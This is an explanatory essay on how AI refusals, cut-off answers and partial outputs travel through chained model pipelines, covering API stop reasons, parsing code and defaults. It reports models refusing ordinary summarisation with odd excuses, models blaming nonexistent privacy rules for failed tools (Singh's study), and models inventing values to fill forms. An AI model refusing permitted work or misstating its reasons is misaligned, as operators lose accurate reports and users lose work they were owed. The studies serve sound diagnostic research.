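# How refusals and partial outputs travel through a chain of AI models

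## What is a model pipeline, and how can a model in it decline or stop short?

A model pipeline is a software system in which the output of one AI model or tool becomes the input of the next. Most of the models are large language models, which take in text and produce text, and ordinary code passes the text between them. The operator is whoever builds and runs the pipeline. The individual models, called component models, often come from different developers because an operator can rent each one over the internet. A stage is upstream of the stages that come after it and downstream of those that come before it.

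Eventually, a model in the pipeline declines its part of the work or completes only some of it, and the later stages continue with whatever they receive. How they respond depends a good deal on the form the refusal or partial output takes, and developers have not agreed on a standard form.

### Why builders chain models

Developers usually use a chain because a task is too large for one call. *Workflow for prompt chaining*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends a chain when a task exceeds the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or needs deeper reasoning than a single call can manage. Typical uses include document review and knowledge extraction. A chain can have as few as two calls. In *Building effective agents*, Willison gives the example of one call that writes a document and a second that translates it.

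Builders also chain models to keep control. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 20 systems in real use and found that 16 follow a sequence of tasks that people set in advance, some with more than 20 subtasks. One of the 16 always runs coverage lookup, then medical necessity review, then risk identification. In the team's survey, 68% of deployed agents took fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than 5. So a person usually gets involved before long, but the step counts don't show how much of the earlier work that person can see.

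Office software already uses pipelines that combine models from rival developers. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a report-writing assistant in which OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it for structure and completeness. This is the default for customers who have enabled Anthropic's models.

### An insurance claim in three stages

A hypothetical insurer handles claims in much the same way. A claim arrives with a medical file of several hundred pages. A first model, from developer X, extracts the diagnoses, dates, drugs and test results. A second model, from developer Y, turns these facts into a one-page summary. A third drafts the decision to pay or reject the claim, with reasons, and a clerk reads the draft and signs it.

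Each stage receives only what the one before it passes on, so the summariser never sees the medical file. If the list of facts has no entry for a heart scan, the summariser cannot tell whether the patient never had one, the extractor overlooked it, or the extractor declined to process that page. The third model gets only a summary of the list. The clerk could go back to the file if the operator provides access to it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that human reviewers should have easy access to the original notes in applications that summarise them.

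### Envelope and payload

The operator's code calls each model over HTTP and gets back a response with two parts. The payload is the content, such as a list of facts, a summary or a draft letter. The envelope is the set of status fields that accompany it. One is the HTTP status code, where 200 means success, a number in the 400s means a faulty request and one in the 500s means a server error. Other fields give the reason the model stopped writing. Anthropic's field for this is `stop_reason`. OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, uses `finish_reason`, while its newer one, Responses, uses `status` and, for unfinished answers, `incomplete_details`.

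Code can read both the payload and the envelope, but a downstream model usually gets only the payload, because the code between the two models copies the text into the next prompt and leaves out the status fields. Information that is only in the envelope therefore goes no further than the first handover, unless a programmer has written code to act on it. A failure is signalled if the envelope reports it. An unsignalled failure arrives with a success status, so the code has no indication that anything went wrong.

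The layers of the envelope can also disagree with each other. In Anthropic's handling of refusals they do so by design.

### Refusals

A refusal is a response in which a model, or a safety filter attached to it, declines all or part of a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three types, each with a different response format.

In a classifier refusal, a separate safety filter stops the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out the format. Trimmed to the fields that matter here, and with the biology category filled in, it looks like this:

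```
HTTP 200
{
  "content": [],
  "stop_reason": "refusal",
  "stop_details": {
    "type": "refusal",
    "category": "bio",
    "explanation": "(a sentence for people to read)"
  }
}
```

The response has a success status code and an empty payload. Besides biology, the refusal categories are cyber harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and general harms. The category is null when the refusal fits none of them. Anthropic warns that beneficial life-science work can trigger the biology filter, though it measures few false positives. An insurer whose files contain reports from an infectious-disease laboratory might still get an occasional false positive.

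Anthropic tells developers to display the explanation but not to parse it in code, because the wording can change. The explanation is a fairly recent addition. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the response contained only the stop reason, and developers had to write the message for users.

A monitoring system that counts errors misses refusals because they come back with HTTP status 200. Batch processing makes them even harder to spot. If the insurer submits a night's claims in one batch, Anthropic returns any refused item with the result type `succeeded`, and only the stop reason inside the result shows the refusal. The filter can also stop the model after it has begun to write. The payload may then contain the first part of a plausible list of diagnoses, and Anthropic tells developers to discard this partial output.

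OpenAI's filters report this kind of event as an error. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers with a zero-data-retention arrangement may get an error with the code `cyber_policy` for a single suspicious request, sometimes in the middle of a streamed answer. Other customers get that code when OpenAI has suspended their access after repeated signals. OpenAI's *Get a model response* also lists a `bio_policy` error code. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs further checks, and that if a check fails, the request stops and no text appears. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that the user violated a policy.

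So the same laboratory report could produce an empty response that looks successful if developer X is Anthropic, and an error if developer X is OpenAI. An operator who switches from one to the other has to rewrite the check, but might not realize it.

The company that hosts the model can add another filter. On Azure, Microsoft's *Default safety policies* apply to both prompts and answers, and a blocked request returns an error that names the category. For Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists `guardrail_intervened` and `content_filtered` among the possible stop reasons, but not `refusal`.

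The second type in Anthropic's scheme is the rejected input, where the request fails a validation or copyright check and the API returns a 400 error. The insurer might get this error when it submits scanned pages, since OpenAI's equivalent error codes include ones for images that are too large, too small or in the wrong format. This is probably the hardest shortfall to miss, because there is no output to pass on.

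The third type is the model-written refusal. The filter has let the request through, and the model itself declines, in prose:

```
HTTP 200
{
  "content": [
    {"type": "text",
     "text": "I'm not able to extract data from this record."}
  ],
  "stop_reason": "end_turn"
}
```

Every answer that finishes normally has the stop reason `end_turn`, so the insurer's code handles this sentence the same way it would handle a list of forty diagnoses.

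OpenAI has a partial remedy. In its structured outputs, the developer supplies a schema, a form with named fields, and the model has to fill it in. A refusal does not fit such a form, so OpenAI gives it a separate place in the response:

```
{
  "message": {
    "refusal": "I'm not able to extract data from this record."
  }
}
```

In the Responses interface, the same text arrives as a content item of type `refusal`. Either way, the model writes the refusal and the API marks it, so one line of code can detect it. OpenAI describes this feature for structured outputs, and an operator who asks for free prose should not count on it. The documentation is also slightly inconsistent here. A comment in OpenAI's sample code places the explanation in the ordinary content field, but the next line prints the refusal field.

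Anthropic also lets developers specify a schema for a model's output. Its *Structured outputs* page says that a safety refusal overrides the schema. The refusal arrives with HTTP status 200 and the stop reason `refusal`, so code that parses the output without first checking the stop reason may receive text that doesn't match the schema.

### Answers that stop early or never start

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the caller limits how many it may produce. The context window sets a second limit. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate label for each limit. OpenAI reports both under one label, according to the entries for `finish_reason` in its *Chat* reference and the current guides to its newer interface.

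| What happened | Anthropic | OpenAI, Chat Completions | OpenAI, Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finished | `end_turn` | `stop` | `completed` |
| The answer reached the caller's limit | `max_tokens` | `length` | `incomplete`, with reason `max_output_tokens` |
| The answer filled the context window | `model_context_window_exceeded` | `length` | `incomplete`, with reason `max_output_tokens` |
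| A filter halted the answer partway | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `incomplete`, with reason `content_filter` |

When a model's answer about a long medical file is cut off, the fix depends on which limit it reached. If the answer reached the caller's length limit, the operator can raise that limit. If the file and the answer together filled the context window, the operator has to split the file.

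The format determines how visible the cut is in the payload. A half-finished form is usually invalid, so the next piece of code will fail to process it. Prose that has been cut off can look complete. If a chronological list of a patient's treatments breaks off in 2019, at the end of a line, the patient seems to have been well since then. Anthropic's sample code deals with this by adding a short notice to the text that the response was truncated. This copies the information from the envelope into the payload, where a downstream model can read it.

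An empty result is the extreme case, and it has several causes. One is the classifier refusal above. Another is a model that spends its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in tokens that the caller pays for but never sees, and OpenAI warns that such a model can hit the limit before it has written anything visible. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. A third cause is that the model treats its turn as complete without writing anything. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns an empty response marked `end_turn` for this reason, typically after a tool has delivered its result. The envelope marks these three cases as "refusal", "incomplete" and "finished" respectively, but a program that looks only at the text gets an empty string each time.

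### Gaps and warnings inside a finished answer

The envelope records why the model stopped, but not whether the answer covers everything the prompt requires. If the extractor lists nine of a patient's twelve drugs and stops, the stop reason is `end_turn`. The list is a partial output, an answer that lacks some of what was asked, but nothing outside the text marks it as one.

A schema helps here only if it allows for missing values. OpenAI requires every field in a structured output to be present, and warns that the model always tries to fit the schema, so it can hallucinate when the input is unrelated to it. This is one source of fabrication, which means asserting a value or finding that no input supports. OpenAI suggests letting a field hold either a value or null, so that the model can abstain, or telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence when the input does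 not suit the task.

Anthropic limits such exits by allowing a request at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields with a choice of types, such as text or null. On a form with 60 fields, at least 20 must therefore receive a value of the prescribed type. In a text field the model can still write "not stated", but a required number or yes-or-no field leaves it no honest way to show that the answer is missing. For forms that exceed the limits, Anthropic advises making more fields required and having the model supply a default where a reasonable one exists. That is sensible for a travel booking, but in the insurer's extraction step it could lead the model to enter "no" under "previous heart surgery" for a patient whose file never mentions the subject.

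The last form is a full answer with a warning. Suppose the extractor completes its list and adds that the dose on one page is barely legible and that nobody should decide the claim based on it. That warning is an objection because it gives a reason not to go on. A refusal is also an objection if it gives such a reason, but an answer that ran out of tokens is only a failure. The API treats the warning as ordinary text, so it reaches the clerk only if the summariser and the drafting model both keep it and the code between them does not trim it.

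### Who receives the result

A model's output can go to code, another model or a person. Code reads the envelope if a programmer wrote a check for it, and otherwise passes the payload along. A model reads the payload and has to work out from the wording alone whether it contains facts about the patient or a message about the task. A person reads what the operator's software displays. In the insurer's pipeline, only the clerk can phone the hospital or decline to sign.

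What happens to the extractor's objection depends on which of these receives it and in what form. The code may store a refusal in the field meant for diagnoses. The summariser may fill the gap with fabricated findings, or soften a warning that the drafting model then drops. The operator's software may automatically send the refused request to another model and continue with that model's answer, which is known as fallback. Or the pipeline may escalate the claim, which means stopping or flagging it so that the clerk decides what happens next.

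## Does a refusal say truthfully what was withheld and why?

A downstream model usually receives only the text of a refusal. If that text omits what the refusing model withheld, or gives a wrong reason for it, later stages can't correct the mistake without going back to the original input. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on how their models should decline, and these rules are stricter about admitting a refusal than about explaining it.

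### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and is used in training it. Under it, Claude may decline all or part of a task and may withhold its reasons if it judges this prudent, but "it should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping". If Claude does help, it should either do its best or make clear where it falls short. It should not sandbag, which means deliberately giving a worse answer "while implying that this is the best it can do". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these rules in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* and thinks that being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

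Anthropic compares Claude's stance to that of a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". In a chat, that conversation includes the person who made the request, but in a pipeline each call to a model is usually a separate conversation with the operator's code. So an extractor that openly declines to process a page has done what Anthropic asks, even if nobody reads its answer.

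OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised twice in the second half of 2026. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version dates from October 29, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that, under the new version's section on human oversight, the model should make its actions legible and flag any disagreement with decisions.

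OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) deals with refusals more directly. It says that a model that cannot fulfil an instruction "should be explicit about this" and then follow the remaining instructions, or simply refuse if it cannot proceed. The rule has an exception for privileged information. It also comes right after a sentence about instructions beyond the model's capabilities, so it isn't clear whether the rule covers requests that the developer has forbidden.

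OpenAI's worked examples suggest that a refusal may not say truthfully what was withheld and why. In one, a user asks a recipe app for sports news, and in the approved reply the assistant says its expertise is in cooking and offers recipes. In another, a developer has told a maths tutor not to reveal solutions, and a pupil demands one. In the approved reply, the tutor suggests solving the problem together and asks for an equation, but never mentions that it is withholding the solution. In a third, a user asks for the full text of a children's book. The assistant does say that it can't provide the text, and it offers a summary, but it gives no reason. People can easily follow all three replies, but a program that asked for sports news might not recognize the offer of recipes as a refusal.

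The 2025 Spec also covers text that comes from other models. It ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The model should ignore instructions in tool outputs, quoted text and its own earlier messages unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the current version.

The way code passes along a model's objection affects how much authority the objection has. Suppose the insurer's extractor writes "do not decide this claim yet", and the summariser is an OpenAI model. If the code passes the note as a tool result or as quoted text, the summariser can treat it as information but doesn't have to follow it. If the code pastes the same words unquoted into the user's message, they count as an instruction from the user. The programmer who wrote that code probably wasn't thinking about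 objections.

OpenAI also has rules for delegation. In the 2025 version, a model that hands work to other agents must make sure they stay within the same agreed limits and respect requests to stop. According to Mowshowitz, the current version adds that the model should not delegate to get around a restriction.

All of these rules are targets, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully follow it. In tests published on its alignment blog, OpenAI measured compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against each developer's published rules, using that developer's own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. These are overall figures, so a model could do much better or worse on open refusals.

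### Safe completions

OpenAI has also replaced its older safety training, under which a model judged the intent behind a request and then either complied or refused. That approach works badly for dual-use questions, where the same facts could help a safety officer or a poisoner. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the replacement, safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It assesses the answer instead of the intent. The model first learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards answers that are directly or indirectly helpful.

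GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor o3 on dual-use prompts, and its remaining failures were less severe. It was also substantially more helpful, because it refused outright less often and instead gave more safe redirections and partial answers that left out anything a person could act on to do harm. Human and automated evaluations both favoured the new approach.

This is a clear improvement for a person reading the answer. Suppose a hospital report in a claim file describes a patient who inhaled a toxic gas after mixing household chemicals, and names the chemicals and amounts. An extractor trained to refuse might decline the whole page, while one trained on safe completions might list the diagnosis, dates and treatment, and give the cause only as "exposure to a toxic gas". A clerk reading the second output gets nearly everything from the page, and can open the file if the cause matters.

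The partial answer is harder for a program to detect. The status fields show that the model finished normally. If the insurer uses a schema, the separate field for refusals would presumably stay empty, because the model has not refused. Searching the text for phrases like "I can't" finds nothing either. The code could detect the omission only by comparing the answer with a complete entry for that page, which is what the insurer is using the extractor to produce.

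Safe-completion training rewards safety and helpfulness, and an answer can do well on both without disclosing what is missing. The model could still say that it left out the names of the chemicals, and the training might even reward this as helpful. Anthropic's rule on partial help would require the disclosure.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps a model's refusal boundary but steers its refusals towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This seems better suited to pipelines because the response is still recognisably a refusal, although code would have to detect that from ordinary prose.

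### When the stated reason is false

A refusal can disclose what was withheld and still give the wrong reason. The model generates its explanation just as it generates the rest of its answer, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the actual cause.

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested for this with 12 simulated business tools, including ones for fetching medical records, contracts and account balances. Each call returned a success status but a defective result: an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code, or a record containing only an ID number. Singh wrote 30 routine requests and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models. Nothing in the original prompts or the tool descriptions restricted access to any record.

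Another model then sorted the final answers into three groups. Some stated that the tool had failed, some presented the defective result as a real finding, and some attributed the failure to a policy, privacy or authorisation rule that did not exist. Singh calls this last kind of answer an unfaithful safety refusal.

With a neutral system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), only 1 of 396 valid answers was an unfaithful refusal. Singh then added an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. The count rose to 15 of 380, or about 4%, with at least two cases from each model. In one, the user asked for a patient's allergy history and the tool returned no usable data, but the model replied that it could not access medical records "due to privacy and security protocols".

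Nine of the 15 cases involved the medical-records tool, which only two of the 30 requests used. Running two requests with four kinds of defect on four models gives at most 32 runs, so the rate for medical records was at least 28%, well above the average. An insurer that processes medical files and fills its prompts with privacy language should expect a rate near the high end of the range.

It is less certain that these answers were excuses. The longer prompt told the models not to share confidential information, and a medical record is an obvious example. Singh replies that no policy restricted these particular records, so the models made up the claim that the rule covered them. I find this only partly convincing, since a cautious employee might also think the instruction covered them.

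Singh reports no comparison run with working tools, which would help to settle the matter. If a model gave a complete allergy history under the same prompt when the tool worked, but cited privacy when the tool returned nothing, then privacy was not the real obstacle. However, the models had already called the tool before they cited privacy, which is odd if they thought the lookup was forbidden. The labels look sound, because a human annotator who couldn't see them agreed on 15 of the 16 refusals labelled unfaithful. But the counts are small and all four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment shows that false reasons occur but is weak evidence of how often current models give them.

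If a model blames privacy rules for a failed database connection, the operator sees what looks like a proper refusal and nobody repairs the connection. Singh proposes a simple check that flags an answer if it uses words such as "privacy" or "restricted" after a tool has returned an empty or malformed result. On the 396 answers from the neutral prompt, the check raised no false alarms but missed the only unfaithful refusal, which blamed the limits of the model's functions instead of a policy. The check has to run at the stage where the failure happened because it needs the tool's raw result, and a summariser further down the chain has only the model's account of it.

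*Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes a similar problem in a news app that uses Apple's Foundation Models. The developer had switched to a mode with looser guardrails to summarise articles. The guardrail errors stopped, but the model often returned a one-sentence refusal instead of a summary. This was in some ways worse, because the app now had to search the text to tell whether the request had failed.

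The developer told the model to explain its refusals. One explanation was that the article was biased and opinionated, although the task was only to write a neutral summary. Another was that the article brought up Visual Lookup, an Apple feature, without explaining how it fits into iOS 26. The second explanation is hardly a reason to refuse, and a program could easily mistake it for a short summary.

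An Apple engineer replied that such an explanation "should not be treated as an accurate error message", though it might provide some clues. The engineer later added that code can catch these refusals only when the model generates structured output. With free text, a program cannot always tell a refusal from an answer, which the engineer said is true of large language models in general. The complaint comes from one developer using one company's model, but this limitation applies to any pipeline that passes prose between its stages.

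### What a legible refusal contains

Later stages can use a refusal only if it states that the model withheld something, what it withheld, why, and who could change that. In the toxic gas case, the extractor could write, "On page 212, I left out the chemicals' names and amounts because of a safety rule set by my developer. The insurer cannot lift this rule, but a clerk can read the page in the claim file."

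Anthropic's rules require Claude to disclose that it is withholding something. In a pipeline, naming the missing item matters just as much, because a general remark that the list may be incomplete doesn't tell the summariser where the gap is. A page number and a field let the summariser keep the gap in the right place and show the clerk where to look.

The reason for a refusal is harder to get right. Anthropic lets Claude withhold its reasons, and a detailed explanation could reveal confidential instructions or help someone get around a safeguard. A model can still name the type of reason, such as a safety rule, an instruction from the operator, an unreadable page or a failed tool, without giving details. Singh's results and the Apple engineer's warning are good grounds for not relying on the model alone to report the reason. If a tool returned an empty result, the code that called it can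 record this and attach it to the model's answer.

Who can change the outcome depends on the reason for the refusal. Under OpenAI's hierarchy, neither the operator nor the user can override the top-level safety rules, but the operator can change its own instructions and a user can override some defaults. If a tool failed, a technician needs to fix it. Under the 2025 Spec, a model that cannot finish a task within its agreed limits should notify the user and seek approval, which comes close to requiring it to say who can change the outcome. But OpenAI also notes there that a model called through the API cannot determine whether a separate user exists or what that user sees. The insurer's extractor has no information about the clerk unless the operator mentions the clerk in its prompt.

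## How does the code between models turn a refusal into an ordinary value?

Even a truthful and specific refusal has to get through ordinary code before another model or a person can read it. Programmers usually write that code with answers in mind, and several of its routine steps can replace a missing answer with something that looks normal. Stripped down, the code between the insurer's extractor and summariser might look like this:

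```
reply = call_model(page)         # stops with an error on HTTP 4xx or 5xx
text  = first_text(reply) or ""  # no text becomes ""
data  = parse_json(text) or {}   # unreadable text becomes {}
drugs = data.get("drugs", [])    # a missing field becomes []
summarise(drugs)                 # the next model receives []
```

Suppose Anthropic's safety filter declines a page. The request still returns HTTP 200, so the first line raises no error. The payload is empty, so the second line produces an empty string. An empty string isn't valid JSON, the text format programs use for forms and lists, so the third line produces an empty form and the fourth an empty list. The summariser then receives the same empty list it would receive for a patient who takes no drugs.

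A model-written refusal ends the same way, because prose isn't valid JSON either. So does a list cut off by the token limit, since it's incomplete JSON. Each of these lines is a common way to keep small faults from crashing a program, and none of them leaves a record. Anthropic's sample code also returns an empty string when it finds no text, but it checks for refusals first.

The first line tests only whether the request went through. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) call unsignalled failures "silent" because they pass every standard health check. Their catalogue covers gateways, which are programs that relay requests to several model providers. It has only five entries, two of them silent failures. One of these two was a bug that deleted turns from conversations. Pandey and Singh discovered it only because a benchmark of conversation quality showed unexplained drops, and most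 operators don't run such a benchmark.

### Refusal sentences as content

Some programs skip the form and use the model's text directly, so a model-written refusal becomes content. In January 2024, Amazon was selling a dresser whose product name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request", as Tangermann reported in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*. DesignTAXI's *Amazon Is Peddling Products With Bizarre AI-Generated Names* describes a hose whose title included the reason for the refusal, that the task required trademarked brand names. In another title, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the model wrote that it could not complete the task "without the initial input", presumably because an earlier step had sent it an empty request.

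According to ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* (2024), sellers were generating thousands of titles and descriptions and publishing them unchecked on eBay as well as Amazon. According to the OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024), Amazon removed the titles and said it was improving its review systems.

Similar sentences turned up in academic papers, though people probably copied and pasted those. Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023) reports that by October 2023 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac had found "As an AI language model, I …" in nine papers. 404 Media's *Scientific Journals Are Publishing Papers With AI-Generated Text* reports 115 Google Scholar results for "As of my last knowledge update", some of which may have quoted the phrase deliberately. That phrase is a warning that the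 answer could be out of date, and authors and editors let it through as part of the text.

A refusal is easy to spot when it appears as a product name, but hard to spot among thousands of answers in a database. *The refusal in the API is always null*, a 2024 post on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a free-text response with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" in the ordinary content field. OpenAI's separate refusal field is null, and the finish reason is `stop`.

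A programmer can search the text for typical refusal phrases instead, but small differences in punctuation can make the search miss refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, collected 360 answers from three small models on how to treat American and North Korean people with current or past mental health conditions. Twenty answers from one model, Llama 3.1, had a curly apostrophe in "can't" instead of a straight one, so the original search pattern missed them and found 71 refusals instead of 91. All 20 concerned North Koreans, so Llama appeared to refuse North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as American ones, when the true ratio was 1.76.

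Code libraries can also obscure the difference. In openai-oxide, a library for calling OpenAI's models, a truncated or filtered answer raises an error, but a refusal and an empty message both give the parsed value `None`. The full response is still available, but a program that reads only the parsed value can't tell the two apart.

### Parsing and repair

When the text should be a form, the program parses it into named fields. A strict parser rejects a half-finished form, but the rejection doesn't show what caused the failure. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) traces unusable outputs from AI judges to malformed JSON, endless repetition and refusals. Because models often make small formatting mistakes, many programmers add a repair step, which can turn an obvious failure into a valid object with the wrong contents.

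This happened at Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research and get cited, as its developer describes in *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026). One Sunday morning, during a user's daily scan, the model reached its token limit and stopped in the middle of a string, with no closing brace. The repair code collected every name and value it could find, however deeply nested, and put them all on one level. The scan scored about two dozen items and found none relevant, which looked like a week without good matches.

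An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the model got this far:

```
{ "item-01": {"score": 8, "topic": "soil"},
  "item-02": {"score": 3, "top
```

The repair would return something like this:

```
{ "score": 3, "topic": "soil" }
```

The result is valid JSON, but it mixes two items and has lost both identifiers. The next function can't find `item-01`, so it uses a default score of zero. At Loud Camel, every item got a zero this way. Two days later the same kind of failure appeared at a second place in the code, and a day after that at a third. No alarm went off, and the costs looked normal.

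The developer proposes two fixes. First, the parser must never change the shape of the data. It may return only the complete items at the start of a cut-off list, or nothing at all, and only the complete top-level fields of a cut-off form. Ordinary software tests can enforce this without calling a model. Second, the function that uses the data must check that it contains the expected identifiers and log a warning if it doesn't. The developer estimates that one such warning would have reduced a four-day outage to a four-minute fix. An even simpler check is to test the stop reason before parsing.

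*templar* (2026), a system that derives templates for radiology reports, has a more careful repair step. Its code removes the unfinished end of an output, keeps only the structures that were already complete, and records a failure if no usable template remains. In the repaired outputs, 80.7% of the candidate values were still duplicates, compared with 5.0% in outputs that parsed normally, probably because the model had repeated itself until it hit the output limit. One value appeared 1,714 times in a single output.

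A repaired output should therefore carry a mark that later stages can read, because it no longer looks cut off.

Other programs pass on the raw text when parsing fails. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a small model produced malformed JSON 30–40% of the time, and the program then handed its output to the next model as plain text. That model received fragments of JSON mixed with reasoning, without the original question. Asking the small model for numbered steps in ordinary language instead of JSON almost always worked. But a refusal in prose then no longer causes a parsing error, which the operator could have used to detect it.

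### Default values

When a value is missing, the program needs a default to continue. In SOC-in-a-Box, the default was to do nothing. The system uses one language model to play every analyst role in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews an organisation's security alerts. For each alert, it posts a card to the team's chat room with a verdict, the reasoning, a recommended action and a button for a person to approve anything destructive.

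*The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* describes an afternoon when the cards stopped. By the time a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day, no card had appeared for most of an hour. Every dashboard showed a healthy system. The developer spent about twenty minutes investigating the chat software before checking the main model's computer and finding that the model was down.

A failover program had switched all requests to a backup model on another machine, as intended. The backup answered every request with HTTP 200, but it was unreliable at filling in forms, and its verdicts came back empty. The code that posted the cards contained this test:

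```
if verdict.disposition:    # empty, so skip
    post_card(verdict)
```

An empty verdict therefore had the same effect as a decision that there was nothing to report, which wasn't an option in this system. The form allowed three verdicts (benign, suspicious and malicious), and even a benign alert should have produced a card. A strict check against the form should have rejected the empty verdict, and the developer doesn't explain how it got through. Comparing the number of alerts with the number of cards would also have exposed the problem.

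The developer's main fix was to treat an empty verdict as an error. If the verdict or its reasoning is missing, the code now triggers an alarm, and the pipeline can retry the alert or pass it to a person. The failover program can also check each answer's content, so that an empty form makes it try the other model. (Here the first model had crashed. Switching models after a deliberate refusal is a different matter.)

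Finally, the developer now sends a test alert through the whole pipeline on a schedule. If no card appears within a few minutes, the developer gets paged. This test is useful because the developer doesn't have to guess where a fault will occur.

The insurer could submit a made-up claim with a known diagnosis and check that the diagnosis reaches the clerk's screen. This would catch a pipeline that had stopped working, but it would miss a filter that declines only reports from infectious-disease laboratories, unless the made-up claim included such a report.

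Researchers also have to choose defaults for their experiments. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), where models exchange estimates over many turns, the code retries a failed request and, if that fails, reuses the model's previous estimate. The main summaries leave out these repeats, but neighbouring models receive the old number as if it were new. In one group of experiments, this happened in at most 3.2% of cases on average, but in one run it happened in 38%.

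The code for *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tries up to ten times and can then record the choice "GREEN", with a note about the error in the field for reasons. The model in the main experiments never triggered this default. If it had, anyone who counted only the choices would have counted an error as a vote for green. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) assigns refusals, cut-off answers and empty outputs the prior probability, meaning the probability before the model saw any evidence. It also flags them so an analyst can find and remove them.

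*MDIA* (2026) describes a medical pipeline with several agents that used to pass on an empty form when a model returned nothing. In the pipeline's worst run, Google's Gemini returned blank content in 20 of 525 cases. The developers changed the code to treat a blank output as an error and retry. If the last retry also fails, the code passes on a sentence stating that the model returned nothing, so a downstream model can read what went wrong, which an empty form would not show. Blank outputs fell to 1 in 525.

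### Forms with no place for "declined"

Software can reject any output that doesn't fit a schema, but this doesn't solve the whole problem, because an output that fits can still be empty or full of guesses.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned operators' shift logs into summaries for dashboards, compliance staff and the next crew. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which listed the sections that had to be present and filled. The model had left out required sections or returned empty lists, and the engineers could find no pattern in the failures. A crew member who saw no pending tasks in such a summary might conclude that there were none.

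The engineers then had code copy everything already in the log, such as times and severity levels, and asked the model only for judgements. This raised the share of summaries that met the contract to 47%. The tests used 15 invented logs, and in every log that still failed, the operator had recorded no system conditions. When the engineers added entries stating what the system had examined and that it had found nothing, the share rose to 73% and then to 100%.

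Readers can now tell a quiet shift from a software fault in most cases, but the code also writes a quiet-shift entry when the model returns no follow-up tasks, which is risky. If the model had declined or run out of tokens, the code would record the missing answer as a finding unless it checked the stop reason first. The insurer's code should write "no drugs mentioned" only if the extractor finished normally and explicitly reported none.

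A completed form can also be wrong. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave 13 models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. In free text, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials. When it had to choose a sentiment on a form with no option for missing evidence, it invented a reaction in all 40. When the form included "insufficient evidence" as a choice, it never invented one.

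Offering the choice doesn't help every model. The nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form and explained why in prose, all 40 times. This is honest, but a parser handles it the same way as a crash. In a second test, about support calls with no transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a small form of its own with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal and suggests training models to produce it. It still breaks a program that expects the original fields, but the program can read and log the reason.

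*Prober.ai* (2026), a tool that questions writers about their arguments, uses a schema in which every field is required but the fields for quoted passages can be null, so the model can decline to quote. The server then silently drops any quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the essay. This keeps invented quotations from reaching the writer, but the result is the same blank whether the model invented a quotation or declined to give one.

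### Empty search results

A tool can also produce an empty result. If the insurer's extractor looks up a drug in an outside database and gets nothing back, the database may have no such drug, or it may have failed to interpret the query. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial services can return the same kind of response in both cases.

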